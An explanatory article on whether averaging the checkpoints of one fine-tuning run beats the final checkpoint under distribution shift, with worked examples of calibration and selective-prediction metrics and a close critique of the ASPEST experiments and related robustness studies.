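# Checkpoint ensembles and final checkpoints in fine-tuning: accuracy and calibration under distribution shift

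## What does it mean to ensemble the checkpoints of one fine-tuning run?

Fine-tuning is the usual way to fit a large neural network to a particular task. Pre-training first trains the network on a big general dataset. Fine-tuning then starts from the resulting weights and adjusts them in a shorter run on data for the task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, treat fine-tuning as ordinary training with a different starting point.

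A fine-tuning run makes many small updates to a model's weights, and training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a software library used in fine-tuning, describes a trainer that saves a checkpoint every fixed number of updates. It can keep all of them, the most recent few, or only the one with the best score on a chosen metric. The final checkpoint contains the weights at the end of the run and is normally the one people use.

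A checkpoint ensemble runs several checkpoints from the same run on each input and averages their predicted probabilities. *Checkpoint Ensembles* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented the method as a way to get some of the benefit of many training runs from one. The interesting case is distribution shift, where the data in use (the target) differ from the training data (the source).

In *ASPEST*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. It classified 99.40% of new handwritten digits correctly, but only 24.68% of the house numbers. Both collections contain the same ten digits, but the pictures look different. That network was trained from random weights, but the same study also fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled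 photographs, to recognise 345 kinds of object in photographs. Its accuracy was 63.45% on new photographs and 16.00% on sketches. Many shifts are milder. The accuracy of a model that predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews fell from 65.39% to 61.40% when the reviews came from people outside its training data. In medicine, the cause can be as ordinary as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes both among the shifts it examines.

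### What gets averaged, and what it costs

A classifier ends in a step called softmax, which turns its raw scores (logits) into one probability per possible label, all summing to 1. Write $p_k(y \mid x)$ for the probability that model $k$ gives to label $y$ on input $x$. An ensemble of $K$ models then predicts

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x).$$

The ensemble's answer is the label with the highest average probability, and that probability is its confidence.

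Suppose a house number shows a 7, and three checkpoints split their probability between "7" and "1". The two earlier checkpoints give "7" probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. The final one gives it 0.05, so on its own it answers "1" with confidence 0.95. The average for "7" is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.52, so the ensemble gets the digit right, but with little confidence. If the final checkpoint had given 0.80 and an earlier one 0.05, the same averaging would have lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to 0.52, so ensembling isn't guaranteed to help on any single input.

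A deep ensemble uses the same formula with different members. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained each network independently from its own random starting weights and recommended five networks as a default. For fine-tuning, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, call a deep ensemble local if every run starts from the same pre-trained model and global if each run starts from a separately pre-trained one. The members of a local ensemble usually end up in one "basin", a region of weight space where the loss stays low on the straight line between any two of them, so they disagree less than the members of a global ensemble. Averaging the members of a global ensemble is more accurate, but few people have enough compute to build one, because pre-training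 usually takes far more than fine-tuning. Studies may use "deep ensemble" for either kind. The one in *ASPEST* is local, since every member starts from the same source-trained classifier.

Weight averaging is a different operation. It averages the parameters $\theta_k$ themselves and runs the one model that results:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k, \qquad \text{prediction} = p(y \mid x;\, \bar\theta).$$

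Averaging the models' weights generally gives a different prediction from averaging their outputs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Weight averaging can fail badly if the models sit in different loss basins, but it is a serious alternative to averaging outputs when they share one. The models may come from a single run or from several. Wortsman and colleagues call the weight average of several separately fine-tuned models a "model soup". *Trajectory Soup* (2026) traces the single-run version from image classifiers in 2018 to several recent methods for language models.

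Terminology varies across papers. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) use "checkpoint averaging" for averaging weights and "checkpoint ensemble" for combining outputs by majority vote on multiple-choice questions, which discards the probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues build their comparison ensembles by averaging logits before softmax. Below, "checkpoint ensemble" means averaging probabilities unless stated otherwise.

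For $K$ members the bills look like this:

| Predictor | Training | Sets of weights to store | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 1 fine-tuning run | 1 | 1 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 1 fine-tuning run | K | K |
| Local deep ensemble | K fine-tuning runs, 1 pre-training | K | K |
| Global deep ensemble | K fine-tuning runs, K pre-trainings | K | K |
| Weight averaging within one run | 1 fine-tuning run | 1 once averaged | 1 |

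A checkpoint ensemble takes less training than an ensemble of separate models, but it needs just as many forward passes, where a forward pass is one trip of an input through the network. Five checkpoints need five passes for each input, as five separate models would, and this computation recurs for as long as the ensemble is in use. With enough hardware, the passes can run in parallel so that the user need not wait longer, but the total computation stays the same.

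The storage column has exceptions. If all the target inputs are known in advance, the checkpoints don't need to be kept. Chen, Yoon and colleagues run each checkpoint on the whole test set during training and keep only a running average of the probabilities for each input. This does not work for a deployed model whose inputs arrive later. LoRA also reduces storage. It freezes the pre-trained weights and trains small added matrices, so each checkpoint contains only those matrices. *ST-LoRA* (2026) builds a four-member ensemble for farm imagery from a single LoRA run and uses less memory and training time than a deep ensemble.

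### Scores for answers and scores for confidence

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the top-ranked label is correct. It doesn't measure confidence, so a wrong answer with 0.51 confidence counts the same as one with 0.99.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes it into account. NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, averaged over inputs, so lower is better. In the house-number example, the final checkpoint scores −ln 0.05, about 3.00, and the ensemble scores −ln 0.517, about 0.66. The three checkpoints' individual losses average 1.19, which is 0.53 higher than the ensemble's loss. This difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss is called the spread, and it measures how much useful disagreement the ensemble contains.

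The Brier score is the average squared difference between each label's predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct label, 0 for the rest). It penalizes a confident mistake less heavily than NLL, which goes to infinity as the probability of the correct label goes to zero. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Both also combine several qualities into one number. For example, a model can improve its NLL by being right more often or by being less confident when it is wrong.

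Calibration isolates one of those virtues. A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, about 80% are right. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|,$$

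where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Zero is perfect. Roschewitz and colleagues point to a known weakness: the result depends on how one draws the bins, and it is unreliable on small test sets.

The remaining measures concern selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers, for example to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident predictions are more often correct, raises accuracy on the inputs the model still answers. AUACC, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, averages that accuracy over all levels of coverage. AUROC, in this setting, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong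 one, and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance.

The digit classifier shows how poorly a model can rank its answers by confidence. It classified 24.68% of house numbers correctly, so a perfect ranking would let it answer 27.42% of them at 90% accuracy. Chen, Yoon and colleagues found that the share it could actually answer at that accuracy was close to zero, because its most confident answers were too often wrong.

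### Calibration and ranking can come apart

Take five predictions in order of falling confidence: right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Answering only the top one gives 20% coverage and accuracy 1. Adding the others one at a time gives this:

| Prediction | Confidence | Result | Coverage so far | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 40% | 1.00 |
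| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | 60% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 80% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | wrong | 100% | 0.60 |

The AUACC is the mean of the last column, 0.80. (*ASPEST* estimates the area with trapezoids instead of a plain mean, which shifts the figure slightly.) With three right predictions and two wrong ones, the best possible order would score 0.87 and the worst 0.29. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the higher confidence. Five of the six pairs meet this condition. The exception is the pair made up of the third prediction, which is wrong, and the fourth, which is right but has lower confidence. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

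Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence lowers the average confidence from 0.85 to 0.60, which equals the accuracy, so with all five predictions in a single bin, ECE drops from 0.25 to zero. The predictions stay in the same order, so every row of the table keeps its coverage and accuracy, and AUACC and AUROC stay at 0.80 and 0.83. The model looks far better calibrated, but its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

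The effect on ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. If each of the five predictions has its own bin, the same subtraction worsens ECE from 0.39 to 0.44.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state the general rule: any rescaling of confidence that preserves the order leaves accuracy at every level of coverage unchanged. The rule applies when coverage is chosen in advance, but not when the confidence threshold is fixed. With a threshold of 0.80, the model above answers four of the five inputs before the subtraction and none after it. Anyone who has hard-coded a threshold will therefore notice a change in calibration at once, even though the accuracy-coverage curve is the same.

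Calibration and ranking can also diverge in the opposite direction. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and attaches confidence 0.95 to everything. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which predictions to trust. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with confidence 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40, which is very poor, yet an investor who ignored every prediction with confidence below 0.6 would never lose. B has the higher AUROC, at 1 against 0.5, but A has the higher AUACC, at 0.95 against about 0.77, because AUACC rewards accuracy as well as ranking. A model can therefore have a higher AUACC just because it is right more often.

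Real recalibration methods mostly behave as the toy example suggests, with some exceptions. Temperature scaling, the most common one, divides all the logits by a single number before softmax. With more than two labels, this can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence, because the top probability depends on all the logits. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently improved AUROC across the hundreds of ImageNet classifiers they tested. Rabanser and Papernot, working with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, found that it improved ECE and left selective prediction largely unchanged. However, in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method that improved ECE the most also lowered AUROC in most cases.

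Unlike a rescaling of this kind, averaging checkpoints can change the order of inputs by confidence, and sometimes the answers, because the new confidence on an input depends on how far the checkpoints agree about it. Averaging can therefore improve the ranking, but a fall in ECE is not evidence that it has. If the checkpoints disagree only a little on every input, the average will be less confident on all of them, which helps an overconfident model's calibration without improving its decisions about when to defer.

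### Three comparisons

The question of whether checkpoint ensembles beat the final checkpoint under distribution shift tends to combine three comparisons that can have different results. Each comparison needs separate answers for accuracy, calibration and ranking.

If a model fine-tuned on handwriting classifies house numbers better halfway through the run than at the end, the simplest remedy is to deploy the halfway checkpoint alone, without averaging. But that checkpoint is hard to identify, because the one that scores best on held-out handwriting may not be the best on house numbers, and labelled house-number data may be scarce.

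The average can beat the final checkpoint even if no single checkpoint does, provided the checkpoints make different mistakes. It can also do so because the final checkpoint was poor, in which case the average may still lose to the best of its own members. The choice of baseline therefore matters a good deal. Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared their ensembles with the checkpoint that had the best validation score, which is often not the final one and is usually harder to beat.

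A checkpoint ensemble with K members takes as much compute to use as an ensemble of K separate runs (a deep ensemble), so it can save compute only in training. If it matched the deep ensemble's performance, there would be little reason to train the extra models. If it falls short, it may still be the best option for someone who can do only one run. The main alternative is then weight averaging, which needs one forward pass instead of K.

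## Where does the claim come from, and what did its experiments show?

Researchers had averaged checkpoints, with mixed results, before anyone tried it on shifted data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Boost Neural Networks by Checkpoints* that earlier methods either gained little accuracy, because the checkpoints were too similar, or relied on cyclical learning rates that risked making training diverge. The claim that a checkpoint ensemble helps a fine-tuned model under distribution shift comes mainly from ASPEST, a method for adapting a classifier to new data with a few human labels. Chen and colleagues posted it in April 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Their experiments used networks that were small even at the time.

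They support the claim with a diagnostic, which follows the checkpoints of a single fine-tuning run, and an ablation, which removes parts of the full method to see how much each contributes. The diagnostic favours checkpoint ensembles. In the ablation, adding checkpoints without the rest of the method made no difference on one shift and a small difference on the other.

### Active selective prediction

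Chen and colleagues call their problem "active selective prediction". Someone has a classifier trained on source data, a large batch of unlabelled target inputs, and a person who can label a few of them. An algorithm chooses which inputs the person should label, which is known as active learning. The classifier learns from those labels, then answers the remaining inputs when it is confident enough and defers the rest. (An earlier version of the method that Rabanser and Thudi (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, describe also used checkpoints to decide which inputs to reject, but without active learning.)

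The choice of inputs to label matters a lot when the budget is 100 labels. Active learning often selects the inputs on which the model is least certain. On the shift from handwritten digits to house numbers, a single model trained this way reached 58.10% accuracy, but 13.18% of its misclassified images had a confidence of 1, the highest possible. Selecting for variety instead lowered that figure to 0.04%, but accuracy was only 32.68%. ASPEST (Active Selective Prediction using Ensembles and Self-Training) also selects uncertain inputs but tries to deal with the overconfidence in other ways.

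### How ASPEST works

ASPEST begins with five copies of the source-trained classifier. It trains each copy for another 1,000 steps on the source data, in a different random order, so that the copies drift apart. Every 200 steps it runs each copy on the whole target set and adds the resulting probabilities to a running average. If $P$ is the current average for some label on some input, $N_e$ the number of checkpoints already in it, and $p$ the new checkpoint's probability, the update is

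$$P \leftarrow \frac{N_e P + p}{N_e + 1}, \qquad N_e \leftarrow N_e + 1.$$

If four checkpoints give "7" an average probability of 0.60 and a fifth gives it 0.90, the new average is (4 × 0.60 + 0.90) / 5 = 0.66. With 26,032 house numbers in the test set and ten possible digits, the whole ensemble is a table of 260,320 probabilities, however many checkpoints it includes.

The labelling then takes place in rounds, ten by default, so a budget of 100 means ten labels per round. Each round has four steps:

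1. **Choose inputs to label.** ASPEST computes the margin for each input, which is the gap between the ensemble's two highest probabilities, and sends the inputs with the smallest margins to the person. An image with 0.48 on "7" and 0.45 on "1" has a margin of 0.03, so it goes before one with 0.70 and 0.20.
2. **Empty the average.** All the checkpoints collected so far drop out of the ensemble.
3. **Fine-tune.** Each of the five copies trains on all the target labels gathered to date, mixed with source data. Every five epochs (passes through the labelled data), its current predictions go into the new average.
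4. **Self-train.** ASPEST takes target inputs on which the ensemble's confidence is at least 0.9 but below 1, samples from them up to a tenth of the size of the target set, and trains each copy for 20 epochs to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. Checkpoints from this step also enter the average.

After the last round, the average is the final predictor.

Self-training means training a model on labels that a model produced. Some of these "pseudo-labels" are wrong, and training on them can make the model more confident in its own mistakes. To reduce this risk, ASPEST uses soft pseudo-labels, which are the full set of probabilities instead of just the top label. If the ensemble gives "7" a probability of 0.92, the loss is lowest when the model also gives 0.92. With a hard label, the loss would keep pushing the model towards 1. Soft labels don't help when the confidence is exactly 1, because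 they are then as extreme as hard ones. Excluding those inputs raised AUACC on the digits from 86.95 to 88.84 with 100 labels.

Including source data in the fine-tuning step keeps the copies from overfitting to a few labels and losing what they learned earlier. Without the source data, AUACC on the digits was 84.48.

Chen and colleagues empty the average each round, discarding the older checkpoints because they are so much worse. On the digits, the five current models together had an accuracy of 24.67% before the first round, 37.75% after the second and 71.14% after the tenth. Emptying the average matters for the claim about checkpoints because it limits the ensemble to the last round of training. Chen and colleagues never suggest keeping a checkpoint just because it adds variety.

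The ensemble is still very large. Fine-tuning lasts 50 to 200 epochs per round, which yields 10 to 40 checkpoints per copy, and self-training adds four more for each copy. With five copies, the final average contains 70 to 220 checkpoints, while the deep ensemble it is compared with contains five models.

### The overall results

In the main comparison, ASPEST had the highest AUACC on every dataset. Chen and colleagues combined single models and deep ensembles with several rules for choosing labels, and a deep ensemble was the strongest competitor on each dataset. The table gives AUACC in percent for the smallest labelling budget they used on each shift.

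| Source and target | Labels | Best deep ensemble | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 100 | 79.36 | 88.84 |
| Photographs to clip art | 500 | 68.85 | 71.61 |
| Photographs to paintings | 500 | 56.67 | 58.74 |
| Photographs to sketches | 500 | 46.38 | 49.62 |
| Satellite images to later years | 500 | 70.59 | 71.12 |
| Amazon reviews to new reviewers | 500 | 76.63 | 77.69 |
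| Small photographs to a similar collection | 500 | 90.74 | 90.95 |
| Product records to outliers | 500 | 87.89 | 88.28 |

The gain is nine points on the digits and between about 0.2 and 3.2 points elsewhere. Outside this comparison, Chen and colleagues tried deep ensembles with unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses the unlabelled target inputs to make a model's internal features similar for source and target. With 500 labels, the best of these scored slightly higher than ASPEST on paintings (58.89) and satellite images (71.17). With 1,000 labels on the digits, ASPEST could answer 94.91% of the house numbers at 90% accuracy, while the source-trained model could answer almost none. The ASPEST results are for the whole method, and most of its parts don't involve checkpoints.

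### Following a single run

The diagnostic addresses the question more directly. Chen and colleagues ran it on the digits and the Amazon reviews. In each case, they used one round of active learning with 100 labels, chosen by margin, and fine-tuned a single model on them for 200 epochs without self-training.

They first tracked the model's median confidence during fine-tuning, separately for the target inputs it classified correctly and those it got wrong. Both medians rose. Selective prediction would have become easier if confidence had risen only on the correctly classified inputs.

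They then scored the run's checkpoints for accuracy, AUROC and AUACC on the target data. The final checkpoint was not the best on any measure for either dataset, and the average of the run's checkpoints beat it on all three. The AUROC result is the most interesting for abstention because a uniform drop in confidence can't explain it. The average must have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the final checkpoint did.

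Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Some earlier checkpoints may generalise better than the last one, which has had longer to overfit the 100 training examples. Earlier checkpoints are also less confident, so including them lowers the ensemble's confidence in mistakes that the final checkpoint makes with near certainty.

The claim rests on a small experiment, with one model on each of two datasets. The results appear as curves with no table of values, so it is hard to say how large the improvements were or whether another random seed would reproduce them. Chen and colleagues are suitably modest, claiming only that the ensemble "can have better" accuracy and confidence than the final checkpoint. They don't claim that it beats the best single checkpoint, so someone who could identify that checkpoint might do as well without averaging.

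The usual way to decide when to stop training is early stopping, which means holding back some labelled data and stopping when performance on them no longer improves. Chen and colleagues consider this and cross-validation unsuitable here because there are so few target labels. That seems fair for a budget of 100 labels. If 20 images were held back and the model's true accuracy were 60%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, too noisy to choose between neighbouring checkpoints. The labelled images are also the ones on which the model was least certain, so they are a poor sample of the rest.

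Yet their settings for the main experiments include early stopping with a patience of 10 epochs, and they don't name the monitored score. The diagnostic model trained for the full 200 epochs, so its final checkpoint may have been more overfitted than those in the main experiments, and therefore easier to beat.

It is also unclear what kind of shift the diagnostic tests, because the model fine-tunes on labels from the target itself. It could overfit simply because 100 examples are few, or because they are unusually ambiguous. The same might happen with 100 ambiguous examples from the source, but the experiment doesn't include that control.

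### What checkpoints add to a deep ensemble

In the ablation, Chen and colleagues started with a deep ensemble that uses margin to choose which examples to label, as ASPEST does. They then added the checkpoints, self-training, or both. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUACC over three runs of each experiment.

| | Digits, 100 labels | Digits, 500 labels | Clip art, 500 labels | Clip art, 1,000 labels |
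|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 78.59 ± 1.4 | 94.31 ± 0.6 | 68.85 ± 0.4 | 71.29 ± 0.3 |
| With checkpoints | 78.09 ± 1.3 | 94.25 ± 0.4 | 69.59 ± 0.2 | 72.45 ± 0.1 |
| With self-training | 83.78 ± 2.9 | 96.54 ± 0.2 | 69.94 ± 0.1 | 72.20 ± 0.4 |
| With both (ASPEST) | 88.84 ± 1.0 | 96.62 ± 0.2 | 71.61 ± 0.2 | 73.27 ± 0.2 |

On the digits, adding checkpoints alone had no measurable effect. The score fell by 0.50 with 100 labels and by 0.06 with 500, both well within the variation between runs. On clip art, adding checkpoints produced a real improvement of 0.74 with 100 labels and 1.16 with 500. Using five separate runs instead of one helped more, adding about 4.5 points with 500 labels to the 64.37 that a single model scored under the same selection rule.

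The first column is odd because checkpoints alone made no difference and self-training alone added about five points, yet together they added ten. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the checkpoint ensemble being a better teacher. They found that its confidence scores were lower than the deep ensemble's, both overall and among inputs above the 0.9 threshold. Fewer inputs therefore qualify for pseudo-labels, and those that do have softer probabilities.

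The results for other thresholds are consistent with this. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, so that the filter excluded hardly anything, ASPEST scored 83.77 on the digits with 100 labels, the same as self-training without checkpoints. The extra five points appeared only as the threshold rose. If this reading is right, the checkpoints helped mainly in selecting what the models trained on next, and much less in making the final predictions.

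Even so, the ten-point gain is somewhat suspect, because results on the digits with 100 labels vary erratically. With six runs instead of five, ASPEST's score drops from 88.84 to 84.51, and with eight it returns to 88.59. It's hard to see why a sixth run would lower the score by four points, so chance probably affects the results more than the standard deviations suggest, since each comes from only three repetitions. In the other three columns, the gain from using both components is much closer to the sum of the separate gains.

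The comparison between the top two rows also does not fully isolate the effect of the checkpoints. The ensemble determines which inputs the person labels, so two different ensembles will train on different data. After ten rounds, the versions with and without checkpoints contain different models. A cleaner test would use one set of trained models and compare the average of all their checkpoints with the average of their final ones.

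Something close to this comparison is possible for accuracy. With 100 labels on the digits, the five final models of an ASPEST run together classified 71.14% of the house numbers correctly, while the full checkpoint ensemble averaged 71.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.49. With 1,000 labels on clip art, the five final models scored 49.70% and the full ensemble 47.76%, but the final models' figure may include the labelled images, which the ensemble's figure excludes. Neither result suggests that the extra checkpoints made the final answers much more accurate.

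### One round and ten rounds

The diagnostic used one round of labelling and the main experiments used ten. Chen and colleagues' results for different numbers of rounds show that this difference matters. The total number of labels is the same in every row, 100 for the digits and 500 for clip art. The scores are again AUACC.

| Rounds | Deep ensemble, digits | ASPEST, digits | Deep ensemble, clip art | ASPEST, clip art |
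|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.85 | 62.53 | 68.39 | 69.44 |
| 2 | 75.25 | 75.08 | 68.79 | 70.68 |
| 5 | 78.41 | 81.57 | 68.80 | 71.23 |
| 10 | 78.59 | 88.84 | 68.85 | 71.61 |
| 20 | 76.84 | 91.26 | 68.50 | 70.57 |

With one round on the digits, ASPEST scored seven points below the deep ensemble. It used five runs, all their checkpoints and self-training, but did no better than the final checkpoint of a single model, which scored 63.10 in the same setting. This seems to conflict with the diagnostic, which also used one round, with the same dataset and number of labels. The diagnostic's longer training may explain part of the difference.

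In a separate test, one round of self-training raised the checkpoint ensemble's AUACC from 66.75 to 67.37 on the digits and from 76.24 to 76.80 on the Amazon reviews. Chen and colleagues describe these improvements as significant, but each is around half a point. Over ten rounds, each slightly better ensemble selects the next examples to label and supplies the next pseudo-labels, and the advantage on the digits grows large. Someone who fine-tunes a model once and is deciding whether to keep the intermediate checkpoints would not get these gains.

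### One run against five

In one version of the claim, checkpoints from a single run can replace several separate runs, which would save compute. ASPEST doesn't test this version, because its ensemble pools checkpoints from five runs. It needs the same five rounds of fine-tuning as the deep ensemble, plus self-training.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Chen and colleagues varied the number of runs, using ten rounds and the same labelling budgets as in the previous table.

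| Runs | Deep ensemble, digits | ASPEST, digits | Deep ensemble, clip art | ASPEST, clip art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.41 | 80.38 | 65.82 | 69.14 |
| 3 | 77.53 | 84.86 | 67.54 | 69.91 |
| 4 | 74.46 | 84.94 | 68.09 | 70.68 |
| 5 | 78.59 | 88.84 | 68.85 | 71.61 |
| 6 | 79.34 | 84.51 | 68.63 | 71.20 |
| 7 | 80.30 | 86.70 | 69.41 | 71.16 |
| 8 | 78.91 | 88.59 | 69.00 | 71.62 |

ASPEST with two runs did slightly better than a deep ensemble with five on both shifts, and about as well as one with eight on clip art. This fits the lower-compute version of the claim, but self-training may explain some of the result. Every ASPEST row includes it, and in the ablation self-training alone accounts for five points on the digits. The table also has no row for a single run. The missing experiment would compare the averaged checkpoints of one run with the averaged final checkpoints of five, without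 self-training in either case.

The deep ensemble is also a weaker baseline than its name may suggest, because it is local. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a global deep ensemble, whose models are trained from different random starting weights, might do better. They rule it out because their problem begins with a given classifier and training several from scratch would take far more computation. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but beating the local ensemble is little evidence of how their method would compare with a global one.

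Neither half of the diagnostic updates the weights of a large pre-trained model, which is what most people now mean by fine-tuning. The digit classifier was a small convolutional network that had never been pre-trained on anything broader than MNIST. For the Amazon reviews, they used RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, but froze its weights and trained only an eight-layer network on its features. The clip-art experiments do update a pre-trained network, a ResNet-50 with images shrunk to 96 × 96 pixels, and in those experiments the checkpoints added about a point to the deep ensemble.

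Finally, ASPEST has the whole target set from the start. It trains on some of those inputs during self-training, and its scores apply only to that set. A deployed model doesn't have its inputs in advance, so using the ensemble would mean storing all 70 to 220 checkpoints and running each one on every new input, or choosing a few that might not do as well.

### No calibration error

Chen and colleagues present overconfidence as the central problem and cite earlier work finding that deep ensembles are better calibrated. However, they did not measure expected calibration error, NLL or the Brier score. Their evidence on confidence consists of AUROC and AUACC, which depend on how the predictions are ranked, and plots in which the checkpoint ensemble is less confident than the deep ensemble. Lower confidence improves calibration only if the model was overconfident and the reduction is the right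 size, which plots of confidence alone can't show.

The closest they come is the share of misclassified inputs with a confidence of 1, which was 0.10% for ASPEST and 13.18% for the single model that chose its labels by margin. Averaging produces much of this difference automatically. Apart from rounding, an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every member gives exactly 1, so one slightly less certain checkpoint among the 70 or more being averaged is enough to remove an error from the count. An ensemble could score close to zero on this measure and still be wrong on half of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.99. A deep ensemble would benefit from the same effect, but Chen and colleagues compared ASPEST only with single models on this measure.

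## Is the last checkpoint usually worse on shifted data?

In both runs of the ASPEST diagnostic, an earlier checkpoint did better on the target data than the final one. If that were typical, the final checkpoint would be a weak baseline for judging checkpoint ensembles. Other studies suggest that whether the final checkpoint is worse depends on how the model was trained. In those studies, image classifiers mostly kept improving on shifted data until fine-tuning converged, and lost little afterwards. A language model trained for ten epochs lost two or three points on unfamiliar maths problems. Confidence is a bigger concern, because it can keep rising long after accuracy stops improving.

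### Three ways late training can hurt

One possible cause is overfitting, an obvious candidate when there are only 100 labels. A model that sees the same few examples many times starts to fit their accidental features, and its accuracy then falls on new source data as well as on the target.

The last checkpoint can also be overconfident. Even after the model gets every training example right, training can keep lowering the usual loss, NLL, by moving the probability of the correct label closer to 1. On new data, the model's confidence may then rise while its answers stay the same. Suppose a two-label classifier is right 80% of the time. If its confidence is always 0.85, its ECE is 0.05 and its NLL is 0.51. If its confidence rises to 0.99 and its answers don't change, its ECE rises to 0.19 and its NLL to 0.93.

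The last is feature loss. Pre-training gives a network features useful for many kinds of data, but fine-tuning reinforces only the ones that help on the source data. The others may decay, and then target accuracy falls while source accuracy holds steady or improves.

An earlier checkpoint gives more right answers if the last one has overfit or lost features, but if the last one is only overconfident, going back to an earlier checkpoint would improve the probabilities without improving accuracy.

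### Effective robustness fades while accuracy rises

Models that are more accurate on source data tend to be more accurate on target data too, and the relationship is regular enough to predict one from the other. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{target}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the target accuracy that one would expect from a model with that source accuracy.

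Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured it after every epoch of fine-tuning. They estimated $\beta$ from a large collection of finished models, fitting a straight line after converting each accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$. For ImageNet as the source and ImageNetV2 as the target, the fit was

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}(x) - 0.4896.$$

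ImageNetV2 is a newer test set that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.

Suppose a checkpoint halfway through a run scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNetV2. The formula predicts 57.2% on ImageNetV2, so the checkpoint's effective robustness is 2.8 points. The final checkpoint scores 80% and 68.8%, exactly as the formula predicts. Its effective robustness is therefore zero, even though its accuracy on the shifted images is 8.8 points higher.

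Those numbers are invented, but Andreassen and colleagues found the same pattern. Most of their experiments used ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet-21k, or on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also took six other networks pre-trained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet to a wide ResNet, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In general, effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then declined. Bigger models and bigger, more varied pre-training sets mostly gave higher peaks. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

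The advantage had disappeared by the time training converged on ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.1, a similar re-collection of CIFAR-10. Some of it remained on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Raw accuracy on the target data rose with source accuracy while effective robustness declined. Going back to the checkpoint where effective robustness peaked would therefore not have improved accuracy on ImageNetV2.

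Two of their results count against feature loss as the cause of the decline, though it looks like the natural explanation. In the main ImageNet experiments, they froze the features of the pre-trained ResNets and trained only the final layer, and effective robustness still rose and fell. They also tried mixing pre-training images back into fine-tuning. When a ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63% with this mixing and to 39% without it, but the mixing preserved no additional effective robustness.

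At the peak, the best JFT model correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet images that every model in the comparison collection got wrong, or about a tenth of them. After convergence, its mistakes were much more like those of the other models. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that models with such unusual predictions would be useful in ensembles.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured raw accuracy under larger shifts. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, on one of the six domains of DomainNet, such as clip art, sketches or real photographs, and tested it on the other domains throughout the run. They repeated this for seven fine-tuning methods. Accuracy on the unseen domains rose, levelled off below accuracy on the fine-tuning domain, and declined slightly after convergence. Accuracy on the fine-tuning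 domain also declined slightly, so they attributed the decline on unseen domains to ordinary overfitting.

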